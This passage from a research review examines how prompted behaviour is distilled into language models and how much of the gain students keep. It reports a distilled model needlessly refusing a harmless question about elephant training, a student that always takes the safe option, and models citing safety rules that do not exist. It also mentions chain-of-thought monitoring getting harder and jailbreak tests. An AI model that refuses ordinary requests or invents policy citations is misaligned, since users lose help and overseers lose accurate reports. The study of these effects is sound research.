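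Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast when they fine-tuned five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on correct answers without any reasoning. Training on medical exam questions, which depend heavily on recalled facts, improved medical accuracy by 3 to 8 points in all five. Training on GSM8K lowered GSM8K accuracy in four of the five, in one case from 75.3% to 63.6%. These results are a less direct test of the explanation, because scores that high suggest the models still wrote out some working during the test.

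### Addition, and the current limit

Addition seems to be an exception. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small, a very small language model, on 500 worked examples of adding numbers of up to eight digits on a scratch-pad, and it reached 93% accuracy. They then trained a student on the final sums alone. Its accuracy without a scratch-pad rose from 0% to 94.7%, which is 102% of the accuracy with one. Other ways of using the same amount of data did worse. Training first on the scratch-pads and then on direct answers gave 72%, and training on both separately gave 61%.

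Adding long numbers is partly serial, since a carry can run from the last digit to the first, but in random sums most carries stop after a place or two. The procedure is also the same for every sum, and a program can generate as many practice questions as the student needs. A word problem, however, requires the student to work out which operations to perform and in what order, and a new problem may require a sequence it has never practised.

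Besides the model's size, the amount of practice probably matters. The same researchers repeated the experiment with TK-Instruct, a much larger model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They mixed 10,000 addition examples with 65,536 examples of other tasks to preserve its performance on those tasks. Its accuracy when answering directly rose only from 1% to 17%. The improvement still carried over to simple word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have altogether, where accuracy rose from 17% to 30%.

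Newer training methods may compress more than System 2 distillation did. Yu and colleagues cite work by Deng and colleagues, who removed the written steps gradually during training instead of all at once. This greatly improved the student's accuracy, though the student was still less accurate than a model that writes out its reasoning.

It is also unclear how far the Llama 2 result applies to current models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested reasoning without written steps on very simple questions that ask for a year of birth but require the model to identify another person first. When the question needed one step, every model was right at least 99.1% of the time. With two steps, most did no better than random guessing. Only the Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated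 text came before the question.

The 7.1% describes one model from 2023, and the largest current models have far more parameters and training data. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some changes of architecture improve reasoning without a written trace. A stronger model could therefore probably learn to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. However, OpenAI expects the same trend to make future models harder to monitor through their reasoning traces.

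### Compressing a debate into one model

Several groups have distilled a slow process closer to Christiano's, in which copies of a model discuss a question before settling on an answer. In the usual form of multi-agent debate, each copy answers separately, then reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, a vote decides the final answer.

In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) found at first that debate barely improved the answers. Copies of the model often gave up a correct answer for another copy's confident but wrong one, or preferred the longer argument. The researchers changed the prompt so that each copy had to say why its own answer might be wrong, name a flaw in two other arguments, and add a new step of reasoning whenever it changed its mind.

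They then trained a single model by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding it for reaching the answer that the debaters had agreed on, with smaller rewards for a short answer and the right format. As with System 2 distillation, nobody supplied the correct answers. Across six models, average accuracy on GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, was 57.6% for the original model, 64.1% for a debate between three copies and 66.5% for the trained model. The retained share of the debate's gain was therefore 136%. On science questions from ARC-Challenge, the share was about 100%, and four of the six trained models did slightly worse than the debate.

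The trained model still writes its reasoning before it answers, so this is a different kind of compression. One reasoning trace replaces up to five rounds of debate between three debaters. The model can still write out a long chain of steps, which may be why this method works for maths when System 2 distillation does not. The main comparison doesn't show how much the debate contributed, because training towards a simple vote among independent answers might have worked as well.

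Luo and colleagues trained student models on debates between five copies of a teacher model, keeping only arguments that led to the known correct answer and favouring those in which a debater had corrected its own mistake. They report that the students improved by 4.8% on average and did only slightly worse than the debates. But most of the teachers were larger than the students or belonged to a different family of models, so part of the improvement is ordinary distillation. When Qwen3-8B learned from debates between copies of itself, two of the three training methods lowered its GSM8K score, and the best raised it only from 88.2% to 88.5%.

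The improvement from debate may come mostly from the extra computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single models with multi-agent systems using equal numbers of thinking tokens, and the single model does better on questions that take several steps. A developer who wants a strong teacher might therefore do just as well by letting one model think for longer. Researchers are still extending debate to other kinds of training. In *MAD-OPD* (2026), two teachers debate coding and tool-use tasks to guide a student's on-policy training, and they are explicitly allowed to disagree.

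Iterated amplification also needs gains to continue over repeated rounds, but so far they have stopped early. Srivastava and colleagues found that one round captured nearly all the available gains, and that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters lost accuracy after a second. Sampling less randomly recovered up to 76% of the loss. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) trained one model on the results of debates between copies of itself. Its accuracy peaked after one round and then fell, apparently because its range of answers narrowed and the copies' answers no longer differed much.

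Keeping several models and training each on its own contributions worked better, with some models trained to write first answers and others to critique them. Over five rounds, accuracy on competition maths rose from 58.8% to 66.0% for Phi-3 and from 22.5% to 28.2% for Mistral. This preserved the variety that debate depends on, but the models still have to debate to answer each question, so the deliberation has not been compressed.

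### Moral questions

None of the studies cited here tests whether moral deliberation can be compressed. Such a test would train a model on only the conclusions it reached by deliberating about moral questions, then compare its immediate answers to new questions with the answers it reaches by deliberating. Dromedary's training comes close, but there are no harmlessness scores for the prompted teacher to compare with the student's.

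It is unclear how much deliberation improves a model's answers to such questions. In Constitutional AI, writing a critique before revising a reply made little difference for large models. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) includes results for debate on HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's choices between two replies from an assistant. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 26.0% alone, 33.3% after one round of ordinary debate and 50.4% with another form of debate. If the model was also choosing between two replies, guessing would score 50%, and debate may only have helped it give a valid answer.

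The results from other tasks suggest that some parts of moral deliberation would compress better than others. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a sister and adds that the sister is obviously being selfish. Deliberation might help mainly by getting the model to set that remark aside, much like ignoring a wrong suggestion in a trivia question. A student could probably learn to do this without reasoning first. Now suppose three siblings ask how to divide their mother's estate fairly. One gave up work to care for her, another still owes her money, and she had promised the house to the third. The carer's share depends on what is left to divide, which depends on whether the promise still holds, and the debt changes all the shares. This is more like the problem about Cindy's eggs, and a student that answers at once may give a confident verdict without working through these steps.

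Filtering would also be harder, because there is no answer key and a model's moral errors are unlikely to be random. A prejudice that affects every sample would pass a majority vote. A better check, similar to swapping the order of two replies, would be to retell the quarrel from the sister's side and keep the example only if the verdict stays the same. That would catch a bias towards whoever is asking, but not a mistaken view of what siblings owe each other. Any filter based on agreement would also tend to discard dilemmas on which the model's answers vary, so the student would get the least practice on the questions that most need careful thought.

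## How much of the prompted improvement survives, and when does the student beat the teacher?

The student usually keeps most of the improvement from prompting, but the share varies widely. In published experiments it ranges from below zero, where training left the student worse than the original model, to more than 250%. The highest figures come from tests where the prompt helped only a little and the student had been trained on the same type of question.

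Snell and colleagues distilled task instructions and worked examples in 2022. Ye and colleagues distilled system prompts and notes on maths problems and games. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated most of Ye and colleagues' experiments with different prompts and a fairer way of choosing the final model. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distilled principles from a safety policy, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) distilled principles from a constitution about an agent's attitude to risk.

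The scores in the table are percentages, except in the first row, which uses Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. For the safety policy, the figures are rates of unsafe answers, so lower is better. The students from 2026 were trained on-policy.

| Context | Model | Work | Baseline | Prompted | Student | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | TK-Instruct 11B | Snell and colleagues | 9.0 | 43.4 | 34.7 | 75% |
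| Four database queries | Incoder-6.7B | Snell and colleagues | 0.3 | 27.7 | 22.1 | 80% |
| Eight database queries | Incoder-6.7B | Snell and colleagues | 0.3 | 28.2 | 27.9 | 99% |
| Medical prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Ye and colleagues | 68.4 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 218% |
| Medical prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Wang and colleagues | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 84% |
| Medical prompt | Llama-3.2-3B | Ye and colleagues | 59.4 | 66.4 | 76.3 | 241% |
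| Medical prompt | Llama-3.2-3B | Wang and colleagues | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 112% |
| Medical prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Ye and colleagues | 46.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 256% |
| Medical prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Wang and colleagues | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 75% |
| Hate-speech prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Ye and colleagues | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.6 | 193% |
| Hate-speech prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Wang and colleagues | 74.1 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 35% |
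| Hate-speech prompt | Llama-3.2-3B | Ye and colleagues | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.1 | 135% |
| Hate-speech prompt | Llama-3.2-3B | Wang and colleagues | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 98% |
| Hate-speech prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Ye and colleagues | 69.1 | 72.7 | 78.1 | 250% |
| Hate-speech prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Wang and colleagues | 66.9 | 75.7 | 73.3 | 73% |
| Maths notes | Qwen3-8B | Ye and colleagues | 75.0 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 181% |
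| Maths advice | Qwen3-8B | Wang and colleagues | 75.8 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 52% |
| Maths advice | Qwen3-1.7B | Wang and colleagues | 60.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 | 39% |
| Sokoban notes | Qwen3-4B | Ye and colleagues | 9.4 | 48.4 | 53.9 | 114% |
| Sokoban advice | Qwen3-4B | Wang and colleagues | 5.5 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 123% |
| Frozen Lake notes | Qwen3-1.7B | Ye and colleagues | 6.3 | 20.2 | 26.5 | 145% |
| Frozen Lake advice | Qwen3-4B | Wang and colleagues | 65.6 | 75.8 | 63.8 | −18% |
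| Safety policy | Llama-3.2-3B | Wu and colleagues | 19.3 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 131% |
| Safety policy | Qwen2.5-7B | Wu and colleagues | 31.5 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 201% |
| Safety policy | Qwen2.5-14B | Wu and colleagues | 23.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 127% |
| Risk constitution | Qwen3.5-9B | Dhoot and colleagues | 44.3 | 84.6 | 53.7 | 23% |
| Risk constitution | Qwen3.8-27B | Dhoot and colleagues | 18.7 | 85.8 | 39.3 | 31% |
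| Risk constitution | Gemma-4-12B | Dhoot and colleagues | 9.7 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 98% |
| Risk constitution | Gemma-4-31B | Dhoot and colleagues | 13.8 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 104% |

The table omits two results that Wang and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B, because the prompts raised its scores by only 0.2 and 0.6 points, gains too small for the share retained to be meaningful. Both students scored slightly below the original model.

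### Instructions and explanations in 2022

In the first experiment in the table, the teacher's prompt described a task and gave two good and two bad examples. The student saw only the raw input. The original model scored 9.0 because it couldn't know which task to do. Given only a film review, it might continue the review when the task was to rate it. Much of the student's 25.7-point gain may therefore have come from learning which task goes with which sort of text. In the experiment with numbered tasks, the original model scored 49%, the teacher 81% and the student 70%, so the student kept 66% of the teacher's gain.

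Snell and colleagues also tested whether explanations of why an answer is right or wrong could be trained into the weights. The teacher and student saw the same task description and examples, but only the teacher saw the explanations. Across ten tasks, the student tended to improve more from distillation when the explanations helped the teacher more (r = 0.75, p = 0.01).

The correlation would be just as high if every student kept only a tenth of the benefit, so a value of 0.75 does not mean that the student kept 75%. The estimate is also imprecise, because with ten tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers chose five of the tasks because explanations helped most there, which tends to strengthen a correlation. Both gains also subtract the same baseline score, so any error in that score shifts both in the same direction.

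Still, the basic idea is plausible, and a later safety paper uses something similar. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes measuring a context before training by its "teacher flip rate", the fraction of harmful requests for which the context turns the teacher's unsafe answer into a safe one. A context that flips more answers should give the student more to learn from.

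On a test of turning English questions into database queries, the student kept 80% of the benefit of four worked examples and 99% of the benefit of eight. Fine-tuning directly on the same examples gave much lower scores, 13.4% with four and 18.9% with eight. For databases whose descriptions were too long to fit eight examples in one prompt, the researchers distilled several prompts with four examples each, and accuracy rose from 14.2% to 16.2%. They thought the student generally couldn't outscore the teacher, except in cases like this, where no single teacher had seen all the examples the student learned from.

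### Students above their teachers

Ye and colleagues found no such upper bound. In their main experiments, where the teacher was a frozen model of the same size, every student, off-policy or on-policy, scored higher than the prompted model. The medical prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 68.4% to 72.2%. The off-policy student reached 75.2% and the on-policy student 76.7%, so they retained 179% and 218% of the prompted improvement. On-policy training did better in every comparison except hate speech with Llama-3.2-3B, where the off-policy student scored 83.3% and the on-policy student 83.1%.

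Ye and colleagues call the hate-speech task "safety", but the model only has to detect whether someone else's text is offensive or hateful. The tests therefore don't measure whether the model itself behaves safely.

For the maths problems and games, the context was a set of lessons that a model had written after attempting earlier problems, without seeing the correct answers. One lesson was to fix one position when counting circular arrangements, to avoid counting rotations twice. Such lessons raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on validation problems from 75.1% to 77.4%, whereas pasting in the raw solutions lowered it to 70.5%.

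The researchers used IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions, to check for side effects. On-policy students stayed within 0.6 points of the original model. Off-policy students did a little worse. Their largest drop, from 67.3% to 65.1%, came after training on the game Frozen Lake. In another test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned the hate-speech prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The on-policy student kept its accuracy on medical questions, scoring about four points higher than the off-policy student.

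The way Ye and colleagues chose which scores to report probably exaggerates the students' lead. They saved the student model every two training steps. For the system prompts, they reported the average of the three versions that scored best on the test itself, and for maths and games, they reported the best single version. This gave the students many chances at a good score, which the prompted model didn't have.

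The prompt's effect was also small. On the 500-question medical test, Llama-3.1-8B answered a net 19 more questions correctly with the prompt and about 42 more after distillation. If the prompt's true effect were two percentage points larger, the same student's share of the prompted improvement would be 143%, and if it were two points smaller, 461%. In Sokoban, the student won 69 of 128 games and the prompted model won 62.

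### The same tasks with better prompts

Wang and colleagues used the same datasets and built on the same code, but they averaged the last three saved versions of each student regardless of score. They also searched automatically for a good system prompt for each model, whereas Ye and colleagues used existing prompts. In the ten comparisons in the table, the median retained share was 74%, and only two students beat their prompted teachers. One of the ten students scored below its original model, as did the two Qwen3-8B students left out of the table.

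Three models appear in both sets of medical and hate-speech results, which gives six pairs of results to compare. On average, the prompted score was 5.4 points higher in the newer experiments and the student's score was 3.8 points lower, so the student went from leading the prompted score by 7.9 points to trailing it by 1.3.

This change comes more from better prompts than from worse students. For Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, the student scored almost the same in both studies (76.7% and 77.1%), while the prompted model went from 72.2% to 79.2%. A student may therefore beat its teacher only because the teacher's prompt was mediocre. The studies also differed in training length and other settings. Wang and colleagues trained each student only once, so individual differences of a few points could be due to chance.

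### Why a student can score higher

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would get the same score, so a student can do better only by departing from its teacher in ways that raise the score.

Practice is the best-supported explanation. Ye and colleagues point out that the student trains on questions that the prompted model never saw. Nobody gives it the correct answers, so it is unlikely to learn new medicine, but it can learn what the test requires. The medical prompt is about 75 words long and contains no medical facts. It tells the model to consider the options carefully, explain clearly and be accurate. Both this prompt and the 6,400 practice replies raise the score, probably by bringing out knowledge the model already had.

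Part of this is learning to answer in the right format. Without a prompt, Llama-3.2-3B scored only 30.7% on the yes-or-no questions about hate speech, which is worse than guessing. Many of its answers were probably in a form the grader could not read. The system prompt repeats the required format, and a student can learn it more reliably than a small model follows it from a prompt. Wang and colleagues measured a baseline of 60.8% for the same model on the same collection of texts, so the score depends on how the model is tested.

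The risk experiment by Dhoot and colleagues separates the effect of a context's content from the effect of practice. The test offered lettered options with numerical probabilities, and the researchers kept that format out of the training set. They also trained controls on constitutions for an unrelated personality. For Gemma-4-31B, the original model scored 13.8%, the control 19.3%, and the student with the best risk constitution 90.5%, so nearly all of the student's improvement came from what the constitution said. Only one of the four students in the table beat its teacher, and by less than three points. We would expect this if practice with the test format produces much of the students' lead over their teachers in other experiments.

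Another possible explanation is that distillation averages out the teacher's random errors. Suppose a prompted model picks the right option in 70% of its samples and various wrong ones in the rest. A student that learns to choose the most common answer would be right every time on that question. Reverse KL encourages the student to concentrate on one answer in this way, but it can't be the whole reason, because the off-policy students also beat their teachers, and they were trained with forward KL, which tends to spread probability out. The maths results also count against this explanation. Wang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each problem, which should have favoured a less erratic student, yet both students scored below their teachers.

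Filtering was important in System 2 distillation, where the students trained on answers that had won a vote. Ye and colleagues compared randomly chosen notes with the best set out of 300, but didn't remove bad replies. Selecting the notes improved the teacher and student by similar amounts, so it doesn't explain why the student beat the teacher. On maths, the student beat its teacher by 2.1 points with random notes and 1.9 with selected ones. On Frozen Lake, the gaps were 6.3 and 6.9 points.

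A long prompt may also distract a small model. Ye and colleagues found that putting notes written by Qwen3-8B in the prompts of smaller Qwen models could lower their accuracy, but training the small models to learn from Qwen3-8B with the notes in its prompt raised it. In a more extreme case, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B won no Frozen Lake games alone, 10.9% with advice in its prompt, and 73.4% after learning from a prompted 4-billion-parameter model. A student can therefore learn to act on advice it could barely use as a prompt, though this one also had a stronger teacher. Distraction is a poor explanation when teacher and student are the same size, because the 75-word medical prompt produced some of the largest leads, while the maths notes, which could run to 16,384 tokens, produced one of the smallest.

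All these tests measure performance on the task the student practised. A medical answer counts as correct if the model chooses the right letter, and a hate-speech answer if it correctly says yes or no. The student's higher scores show that it gives the expected answer more often, but not that it weighs considerations better or can tell when other considerations should override a principle.

### Distilling a safety policy

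Written policies provide a harder test because the model has to apply them to some requests and leave others alone. Wu and colleagues had a strong language model write harmful requests that would violate a safety policy, then kept those where the policy changed the model's behaviour most. They scored each request x as

s(x) = ℓ(y_student | x) − ℓ(y_teacher | x)

where ℓ is the average log probability per token that the student assigns to a reply without seeing the policy. The score is high when the student strongly prefers its own reply to the one the teacher wrote with the policy. The researchers then trained on-policy with reverse KL.

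The students were safer than the prompted models at all three sizes, mostly because they resisted jailbreaks better. On the WildJailbreak test, the rate of unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B fell from 62.3% to 33.3% with the policy in the prompt and to 12.4% after distillation. Other ways of training on the policy did almost as well. Averaged over four safety tests, the unsafe rate was 8.0% after fine-tuning on safe examples and 7.5% after reinforcement learning, against 7.0% for distillation. Most of the advantage over prompting therefore seems to come from training against harmful requests, and distillation adds little.

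Distillation had a clearer advantage on XSTest, the set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original Llama-3.2-3B scored 92.0%. With the policy in its prompt, it refused many more of these requests and scored 68.8%, but the student scored 90.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the prompted model scored 85.2% and the student 88.8%, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave 81.6% and 82.0%. A likely reason is that the training requests were all harmful, so the student never trained on the teacher's needless refusals of harmless ones.

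This result comes closest to showing better judgement, because the student was both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. However, XSTest mainly measures refusals, so a model could do well on it while giving short or unhelpful answers.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found that problem in open-ended answers. They distilled a safety constitution into Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that accepts images, using a mixture of safety and general requests. Judges compared the student's answers on BeaverTails-V with the original model's, so a score of 50 would mean no change. The student scored 64.5 for safety but 25.0 for helpfulness.

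One user asked how circuses train elephants. The original model described the methods and explained why animal welfare organisations condemn them. The distilled model refused, called the training cruel and offered to recommend elephant sanctuaries. Neither answer is dangerous, but a reader who wanted to understand the abuse would learn much less from the second.

The teacher was partly responsible. It already gave shorter, more cautious and less varied answers with the constitution in its prompt, and Wen and colleagues argue that reverse KL exaggerated this change. Adding forward KL where the teacher was uncertain raised the helpfulness score to 45.9 but lowered the safety score to 50.8, erasing almost all of the safety gain. Without scores for the prompted teacher, we can't tell how much of its improvement the student kept. The researchers got better results by first fine-tuning the teacher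 on a mixture of answers that followed the constitution and fuller, more expressive ones. The simpler remedy in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* is to give the teacher a different context for harmless requests, one that encourages it to help.

*EOPSA* (2026) describes two further weaknesses of this kind of training. If the student starts a reply by complying with a harmful request, the teacher has to score the rest of that reply, and the teacher's corrections become less useful towards the end. The guidelines also change the teacher's style, so some of what the student learns is unrelated to safety.

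### Higher scores from cruder rules

A student can also beat its teacher by applying the context too broadly. Snell and colleagues saw this when they distilled altered facts. For example, a model told that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should give that answer however the question is worded, but it should still place the Louvre in Paris. The original model gave the new fact on 34% of reworded questions, the prompted teacher on 73% and the student on 79%, a retained share of 115%. On neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, the original model was right 80% of the time, the teacher 58% and the student 48%.

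The risk constitution produced a similar result. Dhoot and colleagues want AI agents to prefer modest, reliable rewards, because people could then afford to pay even a misaligned agent to cooperate. The constitution doesn't ask for as much caution as possible. It sets a definite level with the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is a gain in dollars. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, average utility is −(0.5e^(−1) + 0.5), or −0.684, the same as for a certain $38. The agent should therefore take a sure $40 over this gamble but refuse a sure $37. It should also prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5.

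In the main test, the correct choice was a likely, moderate reward over a much larger but less likely one. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 87.8% of the time with the constitution in its prompt (the teacher) and 90.5% after distillation (the student). In a further 64 choices, where the correct answer was to take a favourable gamble, the teacher took it every time and the student never did. When the models had to decide how much of a budget to risk, the student typically answered in two tokens and risked nothing. The teacher's median answer was 764 tokens long, and 42% of its allocations were closest to the intended level of risk.

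The student seems to have learned to take the safe option without working out whether the gamble was worth it. The main test rewarded taking the safe option, so the student's retained share of 104% did not reveal this loss of judgement. The researchers trained twelve Gemma-4-31B students, each on a different version of the constitution, and picked this one because it scored highest on that test. The twelve averaged about 69%, and the weakest reached 45%. Students trained on versions that described the agent's character ("I am risk-averse") averaged 80%, compared with 57% for those trained on versions written as procedures.

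The Qwen3.8-27B student, by contrast, kept only 31% of the prompt's benefit on the main test, but 86% of its budget allocations were closest to the intended level of risk, compared with 72% for its prompted teacher and 11% for the original model. The student usually wrote more than 2,000 tokens before deciding. A developer who looked only at the main test would conclude that the constitution had barely affected this model.

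It is unclear why Qwen kept so much less on the main test. The trained added weights covered only some of its attention layers, which may partly explain the difference. The shortfall did not show up in the training loss. At the end of training, the gap between student and teacher on the practice requests was about 0.012 nats per token for the Qwen3.8-27B student and 0.021 for the Gemma-4-31B student. The constitution may have changed Qwen's answers to those requests less, which would leave a small gap however little the student had learned.

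## What is lost or damaged when the prompt is removed?

The retained share compares scores on only one task with the prompt absent, so a student can do well on it and still have lost something the prompted model did, such as checking its own reasoning.

### Putting the prompt back

Restoring the original prompt after training can make a student worse, although a student that has learned to work without the prompt should do at least as well with it. Wang and colleagues, who used Ye and colleagues' datasets and code, found this effect in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task and call it context-induced degradation.

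The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly or games won for seven of the combinations. The last column shows the results for a remedy explained below.

| Task | Student | Original model with prompt | Student without prompt | Student with prompt | Anchored student with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 77.9 |
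| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-4B | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 50.5 |
| Sokoban | Qwen3-1.7B | 27.3 | 51.0 | 32.8 | 53.6 |
| Frozen Lake | Qwen3-4B | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Frozen Lake | Qwen3-1.7B | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 70.1 |

Four of the eight drops were large, between 9 and 18 points. The other four were about two points or less and could be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues trained each student only once. In three of the four large cases, the student did worse with the prompt than the original model did, so training had damaged the model's ability to use the prompt.

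This happens because the loss compares the teacher only with the student's probabilities for a request x without the context c, written π_θ(· | x). The same weights also determine π_θ(· | c, x), the student's behaviour with the context, so every update changes that too. If it changes for the worse, nothing in the loss corrects it.

A company that builds on a model trained on principles may repeat some of those principles in its own system prompt. If the model has already learned to be cautious, the repetition might make it too cautious. This isn't inevitable, though, since researchers found that Llama 2 became even safer when they added a safety prompt after distillation.

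One possible fix is to add a second loss term that trains the student to match the teacher when the student sees the prompt. When Wang and colleagues tried this on medical questions, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% early in training, then slowly recovered. They suggest that when the teacher has several good ways to answer, the student can settle on one with the prompt and another without it while staying close to the teacher in both cases.

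Their own remedy, no-context anchoring, compares the student with itself:

L_total = L + β · D_KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_θ(· | c, x) )

The added term pulls the student's behaviour with the context towards its behaviour without the context, which is held fixed. L is the original loss, and β, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the added term. The method reuses replies that the student has already written, so it needs only one extra pass through the model at each step. If the divergence between the two distributions over whole replies averages K nats, the prompt is mathematically guaranteed to change the probability of a correct answer by at most √(K/2) on average. An average of 0.02 nats would limit the change to 10 percentage points.

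Wang and colleagues measured harm as the share of a student's correct answers that became wrong when the prompt returned. Anchoring reduced this harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by 7.2 points on average. About two-thirds of the total reduction came from three of the four game settings. Some of the harm measured in the games is ordinary variation, because the models sampled their moves and could lose a game they had previously won even if nothing changed. In the medical results, which don't have this problem, anchoring cut the harm for Llama-3.2-3B from 15.7% to 1.6%. Accuracy without the prompt also rose in 12 of the 14 combinations, typically by about a point.

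Anchoring hurts performance when the student still benefits from the prompt. The small Frozen Lake student won 86.5% of its games with the advice in its prompt, and anchoring reduced this to 70.1% by pulling it towards its weaker play without the advice. Anchoring could also make it harder for a developer to correct a model through its prompt. Wang and colleagues put back the same prompt they had trained on, so it is unclear whether an anchored student would also ignore an edited version.

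Damage also appeared outside the practised task. Llama-3.1-8B became substantially worse at detecting hate speech as it trained on medical questions, and anchoring prevented much of the decline. Ye and colleagues had seen very little such damage, but their main check tested how well a model followed explicit instructions.

### Shorter and less careful reasoning

Distillation can also damage thinking models, which write long reasoning traces. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, gave the teacher a worked solution to each maths problem and had it score the student's attempts. Average accuracy on three maths competitions fell for all five models they trained, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B fell the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%.

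A control experiment suggests that the solutions caused the drop in accuracy. When the larger Qwen3-8B taught the same student without seeing any solutions, the student's accuracy rose to 39.2%. When the same teacher saw the solutions, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%.

Earlier work had reported gains from this kind of training, but mostly with short answers or with reasoning turned off. Kaur and colleagues also found that their students did about as well as the original models, or better, with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The losses appeared at limits of 32,000 tokens and above, where the original models used the extra tokens and the students wrote much shorter answers.

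A teacher that is given the solution does not need to check its work, so it gives a low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". In one attempt that reached the right answer, the teacher gave the student's "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student had. Qwen3-1.7B originally wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens. This fell to 2.54 after it learned from the larger teacher with solutions, but only to 3.79 after it learned from the same teacher without them. The student learned to express the teacher's confidence without having the information that justified it. Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have proved that this caused the drop in accuracy.

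In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 correct answers it had written without help, and its score on a 2024 competition fell from 54.8% to 51.0%. When they instead used 800 correct answers it had written while shown the solution, the score fell to 20.2%. These answers were about a sixth as long as the unaided ones and expressed far less doubt.

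Written principles don't contain the answer to a user's question, so they may be safer to distil than contexts that do. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, ranks contexts as riskier the more they presuppose the solution. But an instruction that contains no solution can do similar damage. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes models that were trained on 800 correct reasoning traces they had written under an instruction not to express uncertainty or doubt. After the training, they corrected themselves less often and became worse at competition maths.

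Wang and colleagues, by contrast, distilled general maths advice into two thinking models, and both improved slightly. The advice was to keep checking the constraints and to verify the answer. The comparison is loose because they allowed about 16,000 tokens per answer, less than half of Kaur and colleagues' limit. Still, it suggests that developers should check how a set of principles changes the teacher's reasoning before training a student on that reasoning. If a policy gives a firm verdict on every case, the student might learn not to doubt its answers, even though it no longer has the policy to rely on.

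Some changes to training can limit the damage. Kaur and colleagues found that giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the whole solution. Turning reasoning off during training neither lowered nor raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy.

In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) break each solution into steps and show the teacher only the steps the student has reached and the ones that come next. Where teacher and student disagree strongly, the teacher writes a few more words, and the researchers measure how improbable those words are under the student model. Training gives most weight to moderately improbable advice, because highly probable advice repeats what the student has already learned and very improbable advice usually depends on information it lacks. Across four competitions, students trained this way solved 72.5% of the problems at least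 once in eight attempts, compared with 65.8% for the ordinary method.

### References to a text that is no longer there

Du and colleagues also noticed students writing phrases like "the given solution" when they had only the question, much as Shenfeld and colleagues had seen with "Based on the text...". To find out why, Du and colleagues had a teacher write the next few words from the points where it disagreed most with the student. They counted 507 explicit references to the teacher's private information and only 64 recognisable corrections, so at those points the student was mostly learning to refer to information it didn't have.

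*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, however, reports that in one test of agents, such references did not become more common during training.

In deliberative alignment, developers want the student to recall the absent policy text in its own reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang used a template that instructs the teacher to cite relevant passages, as in "Safety policy section X says that...", and to treat the policies as its memory. The student may, however, cite a rule that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that the two models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect OpenAI's standard safety policies. A developer can check a prompted model's citation against the prompt, but checking a distilled model's citation requires the original document, which a user may not have.

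### Fewer different answers

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared self-distillation with reinforcement learning on science questions. The teacher's context was a correct answer the student had written to the same question. The table shows how often a single answer was right, and how often at least one of 16 was.

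| Model | Training | One answer | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
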